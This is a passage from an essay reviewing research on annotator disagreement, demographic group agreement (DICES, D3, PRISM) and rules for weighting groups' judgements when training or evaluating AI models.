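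A developer can use these criteria to identify tasks that are likely to contain considered differences, but not to identify which judgements express them. Two annotators might disagree about whether a remark is sexist because one has heard the phrase used as an insult at work, or because the other missed the word "not". Kraus and Kroll's own case study shows how easily these differences can be lost. They asked 80 people whether 50 questions called for a subjective or value-based answer, and agreement beyond chance was only 0.21. They then averaged the answers to each question and used the averages to choose between two filters for a company's chatbot. Averaging was a reasonable way to choose one filter, but it hid the disagreement that they had called a signal.

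Explanations let a developer check individual judgements. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. They wrote 1,933 explanations for their labels, then judged whether both their own explanations and each other's supported the labels. Agreement beyond chance rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after the annotators checked their own explanations, and to 0.69 after they checked each other's.

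The rise to 0.50 is good evidence of error, because the people who gave those labels no longer stood by them. The further rise to 0.69 is harder to interpret, because someone who doesn't recognise a coded insult might reject a sound explanation of why a text is hateful. With value judgements, a developer would do better to treat an annotator's rejection of her own reason as a sign of a mistake, and to ask her more when other people reject it. *EVADE* (2025) tests whether language models can write and check the explanations instead of annotators. That would be much cheaper, but a model could also fail to recognise a coded insult.

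A developer who has no explanations from annotators can still look for patterns in who agrees with whom. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides disagreement into four sources: difficult items, annotators who are generally stricter or more lenient, temporary circumstances such as tiredness, and pairs of annotators who regularly take the same side or opposite sides. In its case study, stable individual tendencies and pairs who regularly sided together mattered more than one would expect if difficult items were the main cause. Random slips would not make the same two people side together repeatedly, but a shared misunderstanding of the instructions could, so the developer would still have to ask them why.

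*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) does not assume that variation is all signal or all noise before examining it. The repeat judgements support this caution, since every task in the table had some signal and some noise.

### Ratings from the United States and Germany

Even when disagreement is stable, keeping it may not make a better model. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of whether it does. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each read five responses to prompts that mostly concerned gender. They rated every response on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each of the 1,761 prompt–response pairs.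 An uncensored model wrote the responses, sometimes after being told to answer as, for example, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person.

Raters disagreed in 85.3 per cent of cases, but Ali and colleagues counted any difference on the five-point scale as disagreement. By this measure, disagreement can be high without deep division. If three people all think a response is toxic, and each is equally likely to choose "agree" or "strongly agree", they will disagree 75 per cent of the time.

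Some of the disagreement was associated with annotators' recorded characteristics. Ali and colleagues estimated how each characteristic changed the odds of giving a higher rating, holding the others constant. The last column below shows the effect on a person whose chance of giving a higher rating would otherwise be 50 per cent.

| Group and comparison | Quality rated | Change in odds | A 50% chance becomes |
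| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men, compared with women | Toxicity | −18% | 45% |
| Men, compared with women | Stereotypical bias | −21% | 44% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Sensitivity | +28% | 56% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Emotional awareness | +27% | 56% |
| Black people, compared with white people | Sensitivity | +58% | 61% |
| Black people, compared with white people | Emotional awareness | +44% | 59% |
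| Ages 51–60, compared with 18–30 | Helpfulness | −41% | 37% |

The differences are unlikely to be chance, but most are modest, and people within each group still disagreed a good deal.

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven open models, with one to fourteen billion parameters, on different versions of the data. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored their outputs from 0 to 1 for toxicity and as either 0 or 1 for emotional awareness.

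They first trained models on ratings from single groups, with equal numbers from the two groups in each comparison, and found that the choice of raters affected the finished model. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on white people's ratings instead of Black people's raised it by 0.046. Training on a group's ratings of one quality had no significant effect on the other quality.

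Ali and colleagues describe higher emotional awareness as an improvement, but GPT-4o-mini rated the awareness. Black participants had been more likely than white participants to call responses emotionally aware, so they may have had a different standard. A model trained on their ratings could suit them better and still get lower scores from GPT-4o-mini.

### Five ways of combining the same ratings

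For the main comparison, the researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways, trained models on each version, and measured how much the models' toxicity fell from its level before this training.

| Method | Ratings or labels available | Reduction in toxicity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings, rounded to the nearest point | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Majority label | 1,761 | 0.158 |
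| One random rater | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | about 260 | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every annotator's rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than using majority labels did. They conclude that disagreement contains meaningful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives.

Keeping every rating also supplied about three times as much data as using one label per response. The researchers matched the amounts of data when they compared single groups, but not when they compared these methods. Full consensus left the least data, only about 260 responses if raters disagreed about 85.3 per cent of them, so its poor result may reflect the lack of data more than the value of disagreement.

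The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, though, because averaging achieved 95 per cent of the reduction with one label per response. This result also counts against the researchers' own explanation, because averaging hides disagreement. The average is 3 whether all three people chose 3 or they chose 1, 3 and 5. If a model does almost as well without information about the disagreement, most of the benefit probably came from something else.

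Averaging may have worked because it reduces error. If three people make independent errors of similar size, the typical error of their average is about 58 per cent of one person's. Majority voting is much less effective with so few raters and so many possible answers. When three people rate a response 1, 2 and 5, there is no majority, and the researchers broke such ties at random. The recorded label could be 5, although the average rounds to 3. Many of the majority labels must have been one rater's answer picked by chance, which would explain why this method did hardly better than using one random rater. This was therefore a weak test of majority voting. The earlier jury theorem calculation had only two possible answers, so there was always a majority.

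The experiments with other rating scales support the same conclusion. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with a five-point scale, 0.225 with a three-point scale and 0.198 with a yes-or-no scale. Finer ratings give the model more information about each response, whether or not people disagree. The yes-or-no version also left out neutral ratings, so it had less data.

The training method made a larger difference than any of this. When the researchers trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and group relative policy optimisation by only 0.020. A developer who changed both the training method and the way of combining ratings could easily attribute the result to the wrong change.

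The results also depend on a single AI judge, GPT-4o-mini. Two experts scored 50 responses and agreed with it 85 per cent of the time, which suggests it made few gross errors, but two experts can't represent 1,095 people who often disagreed with each other. Toxicity was also the only outcome in this comparison, and a model can lower its toxicity score by giving bland, unhelpful answers. Keeping or averaging ratings reduced toxicity on this judge's scale, but the participants never rated the trained models, so the experiment doesn't show that women, conservatives or Black users were better served.

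### An experiment that could decide

A better experiment would ask every annotator to judge the same responses twice, at least two weeks apart, and to explain the second judgement. The researchers could then separate disagreements that persist from those that disappear. They would need more than three annotators from each group, so that the majority label usually matched the majority view in that group.

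They would next train separate models on every rating, on averages and on majority labels, using the same number of training examples for each. To isolate the effect of disagreement, they would also train some models on judgements that annotators had repeated and others on an equal number that annotators had changed, with the same mix of prompts in both sets.

Finally, people from each group who had not annotated anything would compare the models' answers without knowing which model had written them. If disagreement is mostly error, every group should like the models trained on majority labels about as much as the others, given enough annotators. If it mostly reflects considered judgement, the groups whose repeated judgements were left out of the majority labels should prefer the other models. With 400 independent comparisons from each group, the standard error would be 2.5 percentage points,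 small enough to detect a 55 to 45 preference most of the time, but not a much smaller one.

The second round of judgements need not be expensive. Ali and colleagues paid their participants about $6,000 in total, so asking them all again would have cost roughly the same. Persuading participants to return may be harder. Only 16 of the 30 people who began the four-task experiment finished both rounds, and people who drop out may judge differently from those who stay.

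## Do demographic groups match the positions that shape judgements?

Even where annotators differ in stable ways, the differences may not follow gender, race or any other characteristic a developer records. A developer might keep women's judgements separate so that a model can reflect how women see a reply. If women disagree with one another as much as they disagree with men, they have no shared view for the model to reflect. The developer would then have hired extra annotators and collected sensitive personal details without being able to give women an answer that suits them better.

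Under Sen's test, a judgement is positionally objective only if others in the same position could reproduce it. This suggests checking whether people with the same group label tend to agree, as they should if the label captures the position behind their judgements. Neither Sen nor the researchers who have measured such agreement apply his idea in this way. Agreement would meet only part of his test, because people in the same position can share an illusion.

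### Measuring agreement within and between groups

Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, compares how often people disagree with how often they would if they answered at random:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators each judge ten replies as safe or unsafe and differ on two, so their observed disagreement is 20 per cent. If ten of their twenty answers are "safe", two answers drawn at random would differ about 53 per cent of the time, and alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.53, or about 0.62. If sixteen are "safe", two random answers would differ only 34 per cent of the time, and alpha falls to about 0.41.

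*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) uses alpha to test whether a group label matters. Its group association index is alpha for pairs of people inside a group, divided by a similar figure for pairs with one person inside the group and one outside. A ratio above 1 means that members agree with each other more than with outsiders. A ratio near 1 means that the judgement hardly depends on position if both figures are high, or that people disagree for reasons the label does not capture if both are low.

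To see whether a ratio could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle the demographic profiles among the annotators while keeping the answers fixed, and recalculate the ratio many times. Simpler tests that treat every label as independent can mislead, because one annotator with unusual standards could have supplied dozens of labels. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) used such a test on about 3,000 labels that 34 workers gave to social media posts about US elections. It found that how often workers used the label "hate speech" varied with their ideology, with a strength of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

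### Safety judgements from 104 people

Comparing groups takes far more annotators per item than the usual three to five. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each person answered 16 questions about possible harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. The researchers removed 19 people for careless work, leaving 104. A companion dataset has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from people in the United States and India.

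Prabhakaran and colleagues applied their method to the 104 people. They counted a person as judging a conversation unsafe if that person answered "yes" to any of the questions. The asterisks mark ratios that were unlikely to arise by chance.

| Group | People | Agreement within group | Agreement with outsiders | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| Women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
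| White | 25 | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 |
| Latine | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14* |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26* |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75* |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13* |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20* |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54* |

Members of each of these groups agreed little with one another. Latine women, the most cohesive group, had an alpha of only 0.238. Neither gender alone nor age made a reliable difference. After the researchers corrected for the number of groups compared, only the ratio for white men remained statistically significant.

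Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the white men's agreement to their strong tendency to call conversations safe, which they did nearly three times as often as they called them unsafe. This tendency can't fully explain the agreement, because people who shared it but chose at random which conversations to call unsafe would have an alpha near zero. The nine men must also have agreed to some extent about which conversations were unsafe.

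Which group appears to agree most can depend on the measure. By alpha, Latine people agreed with one another more than any other racial group did. But when Aroyo and colleagues measured the share of each group that chose its most popular answer, white people agreed the most. This second measure doesn't correct for one answer being much more common than the others, so groups that usually say "safe" score higher.

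Region may be a better guide than gender to the positions that shape judgements. Prabhakaran and colleagues also studied D3, in which 4,309 people from 21 countries judged whether social media posts were offensive. The ratio of agreement within a group to agreement with outsiders was 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.22 for Western Europe, but close to 1 for the regions centred on India and China. It was 0.98 for men and 1.02 for women. The highest ratio, 2.2, was for people over 50 in the Chinese cultural region, mostly because they hardly agreed with outsiders (0.061). Their agreement with each other was only modest (0.137).

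### Combined identities

Grouping people by a single characteristic can hide differences between them. The 25 white people in DICES agreed with each other slightly less than with everyone else, but the white men were relatively united and the white women were not. In D3, the ratio for women overall was close to 1, but it was 1.31 in North America and 0.66 in the Indian cultural region.

Social scientists use the term intersectionality for the idea that a combination of characteristics can produce experiences that none of them produces alone. The tradeswoman who objected to the reply about becoming an electrician may notice something that women or building workers in general would not.

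Combining demographic characteristics quickly leaves very few people in each group. DICES has nine white men and two white millennials. A position defined by too many characteristics is over-described and fits only one person, like the frightened man's in Sen's umbrella example. A developer can choose the combinations in advance and also check whether newly recruited members of each group agree with the existing ones.

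### Why averages differ when individuals are hard to predict

Groups can differ on average even if group membership is a poor predictor of each person's judgement. Suppose that 55 per cent of women and 45 per cent of men prefer response *a* to response *b*. Two women agree 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5 per cent of the time, as do two men, while a woman and a man agree 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 49.5 per cent of the time. Someone who guessed each person's choice from their gender would be right 55 per cent of the time, only slightly better than chance. But the difference would show clearly in a survey of a thousand people from each group, and the two groups have opposite majorities.

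The ecological fallacy is the assumption that an individual thinks as her group does on average. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) give the example of earlier research in which white annotators were more likely on average to label African American English as toxic. This does not mean that any particular white annotator would do so.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, measured the size of such differences in DICES, D3 and the offensive-comment dataset POPQUORN. No single characteristic explained more than 6.2 per cent of the variation in people's answers to the same item, and in DICES none explained more than 1.7 per cent. Overall, pairs of people agreed between 63 and 71 per cent of the time, and the rate for pairs from the same group differed from the rate for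 pairs from different groups by at most 3.1 percentage points in either direction.

These small percentages can reflect sizeable differences between groups. In the example, gender explains only 1 per cent of the variation. With two equal groups and an item that divides people evenly, 6.2 per cent would mean that about 62 per cent of one group are in favour and about 62 per cent of the other are against. Ali and colleagues likewise found significant differences between groups' average ratings, although alpha for toxicity within the groups was only 0.33 to 0.44.

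The percentage of variation explained is also a poor measure of how much a small group's judgements differ from everyone else's. Suppose that 2 per cent of annotators belong to a group that calls a remark hateful 90 per cent of the time, while everyone else is evenly split. Group membership explains little more than 1 per cent of the variation, because so few people belong to the group. A developer who dropped the group because of this figure would lose the kind of judgement that keeping groups' judgements separate should preserve.

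Something like this may have happened in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), which examined labels for sexist tweets. Differences between the tweets accounted for 92 per cent of the variation, and demographics and everything else accounted for the other 8 per cent. Yet annotators from Africa had 0.06 times the odds of calling a tweet sexist, which would lower a 50 per cent chance to about 6 per cent. Both results could be true if few of the annotators came from Africa.

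### Predicting annotators from their profiles

If demographic groups matched positions closely, telling a model an annotator's group should help it predict her judgements. Orlikowski and colleagues tested this in 2023 on 5,002 annotators from the dataset used for jury learning. They started with Davani and colleagues' system, which has a separate output layer for each annotator, and added a layer shared by everyone in the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation group. As a control, they trained the system again with annotators assigned to groups at random.

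Grouping annotators by their real demographics worked no better than grouping them at random. For women's ratings, the system scored 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with the real gender groups and 62.4 with random groups. None of the differences was significant for gender or any other characteristic. But the system had already learned from each woman's own ratings, so knowing her gender may have added little. The comments also covered all kinds of toxicity, and the researchers expected group layers to help more with comments about the groups themselves.

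Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) removed the first of these limitations in a follow-up, *Beyond Demographics*. They combined five datasets, including DICES, for a total of 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. They then trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict each rating from one of three inputs: the text alone; the text and the annotator's age, gender, race and education; or the text and an arbitrary number identifying the annotator.

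When the model had been given other ratings by the same people, their demographic profiles improved its predictions of how they would rate new texts. Using a number to identify each person improved the predictions much more, and adding profiles to these numbers made no further difference. When the researchers tested the model on people whose ratings it had not been given, the profiles gave almost no advantage over the text alone.

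The researchers then found out why the profiles had helped. The gains were largest for annotators whose combination of characteristics nobody else shared, and there was no consistent gain for people with common profiles. The model had been using unusual profiles to identify individual annotators. It had learned how one 40-year-old Latina graduate rated texts, for example, but nothing about Latinas, graduates or 40-year-olds in general. The problem of the over-described position therefore also occurs in trained models.

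Annotators' identifying numbers help predict their ratings of new texts, which shows that some of the variation that demographics don't explain is stable. Random errors could not be predicted from a person's earlier ratings. Annotators have individual standards, which may come from their temperament, their morals or experiences that no questionnaire recorded.

The evidence is mixed. *Beyond Demographics* cites a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which profiles improved predictions of individual ratings and identifying numbers made them worse. *Beyond Demographics* suggests that the datasets and model design may explain the conflict. Groups can also differ even when profiles predict individual ratings poorly, as the example of the 55 to 45 split shows.

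### When different samples set the preference

A developer who must choose one response for everybody needs to know what people prefer on average, so even modest group differences can matter. In the example, a sample of women would choose *a* and a sample of men would choose *b*. Any group whose average differs from the sample's may therefore get a response that most of its members like less.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) provides data for studying this question. The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples meant to represent the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants described their backgrounds and values, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, rating responses on a scale from 1 to 100 without seeing the numbers. A developer can use the ratings to find which model one sample likes best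 and check how well that model suits everyone else.

PRISM is much less useful for testing whether people in a group agree. Participants wrote their own prompts, so two people seldom judged the same responses. Groups also differed somewhat in the topics they raised, although each topic came up among people from a wide range of backgrounds. If one group rates a model lower, its members may have different values or may have asked harder questions.

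People can also only choose between the responses they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, a religious annotator and an atheist may both pick the one with the kindest wording, and they will appear to agree in the dataset.

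Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts. The researchers selected three of the responses to span a difference in values, such as traditional versus secular, or personal autonomy versus economic and physical security. The fourth was an ordinary reply from a Llama model. In every country, people's choices varied widely along both of these differences, so nationality didn't identify a shared set of values.

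The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same prompts in English. Almost all the answers leaned towards secular values and personal autonomy, which covered only 41 per cent of people's preferences. The main analysis excluded every case in which someone chose the ordinary Llama reply, which may make the models look less representative than they are. GPT-4o classified the models' answers and was right 80 to 91 per cent of the time on the selected responses.

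Their remedy is to ask one model to write four responses at once that represent diverse values. A set of four included a traditional response 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 15 per cent under the usual method, which draws each response independently. The researchers then tried to train models towards particular values using prompts from PRISM. Models fine-tuned on independently drawn responses did little better than chance against the originals, while those fine-tuned on the deliberately varied responses won about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons.

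Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure how much people agree about the same responses. Annotators explained their choices in 44 per cent of comparisons. Ten people are very few to divide by gender or age, and the varied responses may make people look more divided than they would be over the replies they usually get. But the result is a good reason not to conclude from older preference datasets that groups hardly differ, since the annotators for those datasets may never have seen the responses that would divide them.

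### Experience and being the target of a remark

Aroyo and colleagues used demographics in DICES as substitutes for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. A developer could instead ask annotators about those experiences. For the reply about becoming an electrician, having worked on a building site is probably more relevant than being a woman aged 30 to 40. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) takes this approach, using what people said about their professions, hobbies, attitudes and relationships to predict their judgements.

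Professional experience seems to make a large difference in DICES. Safety experts and the majority of ordinary annotators disagreed on 34 per cent of the conversations, and in nearly all of these the expert called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe. The experts may notice risks that others miss, or they may have learned to be strict in their job.

A general demographic comparison can also miss the position of being a remark's target. The 2023 paper by Orlikowski and colleagues cites research by Goyal and others in which members of some groups, such as LGBTQ people, tended to find content attacking their own group more toxic. Members of such a group may share a position only on those items. Suppose they agree 65 per cent of the time on most remarks but 90 per cent of the time on the one in twenty aimed at them. Their overall agreement is then about 66 per cent, and a developer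 who looked only at this figure would think they had little in common. About 22 per cent of the 350 DICES conversations concerned race and 10 per cent concerned gender, so agreement averaged over all the conversations could hide stronger agreement on those topics.

Annotators can also say which parts of their identity mattered to their judgements. In the fairness study by Arzberger and colleagues, annotators' answers sometimes changed from one passage to the next.

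Inferring groups from people's answers avoids choosing categories in advance, and it may take only a few answers. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes work by Kanclerz and colleagues in which a few of a person's labels on highly controversial texts were enough to predict that person's other labels significantly better than a general model could. A developer may therefore learn more from someone's answers about five contested remarks than from their age and gender.

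Sen's test doesn't work the same way for these inferred groups, though. A method that groups people because they agree will produce groups whose members agree, even if they agree only because of random slips. The developer has to check whether the members still agree on new items, and even that would not show what position they share. Arzberger and colleagues also object that inferring people's positions from their behaviour treats them as objects of prediction and gives them no chance to interpret their own judgements.

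### Simulated annotators

Recruiting enough people from every group is expensive, so some researchers have asked a language model to answer as, for example, a Black woman in her fifties with a college degree. When Orlikowski and colleagues tried this with Llama 3 models that had no special training for the task, adding the profile sometimes made predictions better and sometimes worse, and the models predicted individual ratings poorly.

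Wang and colleagues ran a larger test with nine models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models predicted whether each annotator would find a text offensive, first from the text alone, then with the annotator's profile. A third version also required them to reason about how someone with that profile might react. The researchers averaged the predictions for each group and for all the annotators, and compared these averages with people's real answers.

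| Information used | Accuracy for individuals | Squared error for groups | Squared error for everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text only | 58.7% | 0.263 | 0.191 |
| Text and profile | 58.9% | 0.230 | 0.132 |
| Text, profile and reasoning | 58.8% | 0.235 | 0.128 |

Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so the models were poor at predicting individuals, and the profiles hardly helped. The profiles improved predictions of averages more. Wang and colleagues explain that individual quirks cancel out in an average, which makes the small effects of demographics easier to see.

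Part of the improvement may arise simply because profiles make the model's answers vary. A model that sees only the text tends to give the same answer for every annotator, and so to predict that either everyone or nobody will be offended. Varied answers move the predicted share of offended annotators away from these extremes and usually closer to the truth, even if the model has learned nothing about the groups. Researchers could test this by giving the model shuffled profiles, which would serve the same purpose as the random groups in the 2023 experiment.

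Even with profiles, the predictions for groups were too poor to replace annotators. Always predicting that half of a group would be offended gives an average squared error of at most 0.25, and the prompted models' error was 0.23. Training smaller models on the task reduced the error to about 0.18. The prompted models were not among the most capable available in October 2026, so more capable ones may predict better.

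Simulated annotators would also be unsuitable for testing whether a group shares a position. Orlikowski and colleagues discuss evidence that models given a demographic profile understate the differences within a group, often putting most of their probability on a single answer. A hundred simulated women might therefore agree with one another far more than a hundred real women do, and a developer could wrongly conclude that women share a position.

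## How much should each group count when a system must give one answer?

A developer who keeps groups' judgements separate can summarise them in many ways, but a system that must give one answer needs one summary. Suppose a moderation filter must block or allow a remark about a minority. Of a hundred annotators, twenty belong to the group the remark targets, and eighteen of them object to it. Sixteen of the other eighty also object. The filter blocks the remark if objections make up more than half of the judgements after any weighting.

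| Whom the developer counts | Weight of the targeted group | Share against | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every person equally | 20% | 34% | Passes |
| Both groups equally | 50% | 55% | Fails |
| Only the targeted group | 100% | 90% | Fails |

With pooled data, the developer would know only the first of these figures. With separate data, the developer can also work out where the result changes. If w is the targeted group's share of the total weight, then

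share against = 90w + 20(1 − w) = 20 + 70w per cent

This exceeds 50 per cent when w is greater than 3/7, which means counting each member of the targeted group more than three times as much as anyone else. The annotators' answers can't show whether that is too much.

The result also depends on the threshold. If the filter blocked anything that a third of annotators objected to, it would block this remark even with everyone counted equally. A low threshold protects small groups without anyone recording who belongs to them, but it would also block criticism of a politician whom a third of the annotators support.

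### Counting people or counting groups

An advantage of counting every person equally is that nobody has to justify giving one annotator's judgement more weight than another's. If the annotators resemble the users, the result also approximates how the users would vote.

The targeted group can hardly ever win. Even if all twenty of its members objected, the total would reach only 36 per cent. A group that made up 2 per cent of the annotators would need the support of about 49 per cent of everyone else. In ordinary politics, people who lose one vote can hope to be in the majority on the next issue, but a small group is always in the minority on remarks about itself.

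Giving each group equal weight prevents this, but the result depends on how the developer divides people up. Suppose the developer splits the other eighty annotators into two regional groups of forty, and 20 per cent of each group object. The average over three groups is (90 + 20 + 20)/3, or 43 per cent, and the remark passes. If the developer instead splits the targeted group into men and women who object equally often, the same judgements give an average of 67 per cent. Fixing the groups before seeing any judgements would prevent deliberate manipulation but wouldn't make one division more correct than another.

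### Priority to the people a remark targets

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, give two reasons for paying special attention to the group a statement targets. Its members would suffer most if the statement is harmful, and they probably have the most relevant experience of the harms their group faces. Either reason can apply without the other. People may suffer from a remark without understanding it better than others do, and a historian may recognise a slur that was never aimed at her.

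They built a system to find comments on which the targeted group and the majority disagree. One language model reads a comment and names the groups it may harm. A second predicts how each annotator from those groups would rate the comment, using the annotator's demographic profile and answers to a short survey about their experiences online.

The researchers tested it on the comments used for jury learning. Its predictions of the targeted group's average rating were off by an average of 0.59 points on the 0-to-4 toxicity scale, compared with 0.76 for a model that ignored who the annotators were. Since only five people rated each comment, a group's average could come from one or two of them. The system must also identify the targeted group before it can predict that group's rating. In a check of 100 comments, it named exactly the right groups 58 per cent of the time and got at least a partial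 match 81 per cent of the time.

Members of a targeted group also disagree with each other, and the system predicts how much. Fleisig and colleagues treat such disagreement as a reason for extra care. They would use the group's predicted rating to flag a comment for human moderators, or to identify where a developer should ask more people from that group, but not to settle the matter. In the example, a moderator would learn that 90 per cent of one group objects, compared with 20 per cent of the other, and could find out why before deciding.

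Letting the targeted group decide outright would be riskier, because a powerful group could suppress criticism of itself. Bankers, for example, could block a joke about bankers if 90 per cent of them objected to it. Some remarks also have more than one target. A claim that a religion oppresses its women may insult believers, but some of the women it defends are believers too. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that their method is harder to apply to text that sets one group against another.

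### Priority to the worst off

A developer could instead protect whoever would fare worst under each decision, as max-min training aims to do. Rawls's veil of ignorance offers an argument for this. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, proposed choosing principles for AI from behind the veil. One advantage of this proposal, according to *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, is that the public can evaluate principles more easily than large datasets of individual choices.

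A person behind the veil doesn't know whether she will belong to the group that a remark targets. Rawls thought that people in this position would protect the worst off, while the economist John Harsanyi argued that they would maximise average well-being. Suppose allowing the remark lowers the well-being of each member of the targeted group by 3 units, and blocking it lowers everyone else's by 1 unit. If she has a 20 per cent chance of being in the group, her expected loss is 0.6 units from allowing the remark and 0.8 units from blocking it. Someone who maximises the average would therefore allow the remark, while someone who protects the worst off would block it, because a loss of 3 is worse than a loss of 1. If the remark lowered each member's well-being by 10 units, both would block it.

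As with max-min training, the developer can't work out these losses from the annotators' choices alone. The developer also has to decide what "worst off" means. The bankers may lose more than anyone else from the joke about them and still be better off than most people who hear it. The rule would protect them if "worst off" refers only to the effects of this decision, but not if it refers to people's lives as a whole.

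### Limits that no vote can override

All of these rules can produce a bad result if enough annotators are mistaken or hostile, so a developer may want limits that apply whatever the annotators think. The law can supply some of them. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, advances a law-first approach to alignment and describes how earlier commentators compared law to an umpire who calls foul. Laws have an authority that paid annotators lack, at least where citizens can vote out the lawmakers. A developer can also ask experts to set limits, for example on advice about medicines, where counting opinions makes little sense.

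Laws differ between countries, and some require discrimination. They also permit much that people reasonably find demeaning, so in many places a disputed remark would be legal and the developer would still have to decide how to treat it. Experts know more than most annotators about some harms, but they can share blind spots, and somebody has to choose the experts.

Even firm limits need interpreting, so they take some decisions away from annotators but leave other people to decide what the limits mean. Buyl and colleagues compare annotators to judges, who also have to weigh conflicting principles. An annotator might have to weigh being accurate about a patient's symptoms against not frightening the patient. Legal precedents develop slowly, case by case, which leaves time for review and correction. But an annotator's choice between two responses leaves no record of how the annotator weighed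 the principles, and a trained model can repeat that choice across millions of conversations.

### Which disagreements to preserve

The rules so far weight judgements that have already been collected. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, start earlier, by asking which disagreements can improve a system and whose perspectives a developer needs. They worry about "perspectival homogenisation", where some step in development unjustifiably removes or weakens relevant disagreement. Majority labels remove a minority's judgement, and averaging weakens it. A developer can also lose disagreement by never recruiting the people who would disagree.

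They concentrate on what disagreement can teach, and draw on four lines of research:

- People with different backgrounds bring different knowledge to a task, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes. People in a group of similar members tend to overestimate how much they all know, and feel more pressure to conform.
- Members of marginalised groups may have developed concepts and habits of attention that help them recognise harms others miss.
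- People who expect disagreement look harder for evidence and examine the other side's claims more carefully.
- Disagreement is itself evidence about how confident to be. Someone who learns that annotators were divided over the data behind a filter has reason to trust the filter less.

These benefits also apply to questions of fact. Fazelpour and Fleisher give the example of an evaluator who sees that someone could expose private information by combining a model's output with other datasets. If the other evaluators don't know about those datasets, a majority vote discards her warning even though she is right, so the developer should ask for her reasons before counting votes.

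They also deny that every minority position deserves to be preserved. Like many standpoint theorists, they hold that belonging to a marginalised group doesn't by itself give someone the relevant insight. Recruiting twenty annotators from the targeted group could therefore give a developer false confidence. They suggest working with community leaders, advocacy groups and civil society organisations instead. This would probably bring in better-informed people who can give good reasons for their judgements. But leaders and activists may hold views that most members of their group reject, so their judgements would be a poor estimate of what the group as a whole thinks.

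The framework is less useful once people have heard one another's reasons and still disagree. Fazelpour and Fleisher discuss a proposal that models should give equal space to competing views that are equally justified. Where there is a justified consensus, models should present views in proportion to their support, because equal space would exaggerate the standing of outliers. A developer could extend this to weighting groups, using equal weights in the first case and population shares in the second. That extension goes beyond what they propose, and a filter's single answer can't be divided between the sides. Someone would also have to judge whether the consensus was justified. In the example, that means deciding whether the eighty annotators have good reason to think the remark harmless, which the vote was meant to settle.

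### Alignment as the fair treatment of claims

Gabriel (2025), in *A Matter of Principle*, a talk he wrote with Geoffrey Keeling, argues that developers should align AI with principles that come out of a fair process. Others say that an AI system should follow human intentions, or that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling think both accounts are incomplete, because they give too little guidance when a system affects several parties and neglect the need to justify its behaviour to everyone it affects, including people with different beliefs about what is valuable.

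*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly describes a system as working well when it responds to the needs of both its users and society, in a way that fits principles people have reached through fair deliberation and actively endorse. These principles may vary with local customs and the system's purpose, so the remark might be acceptable in a novelist's draft but not in a chatbot for schools.

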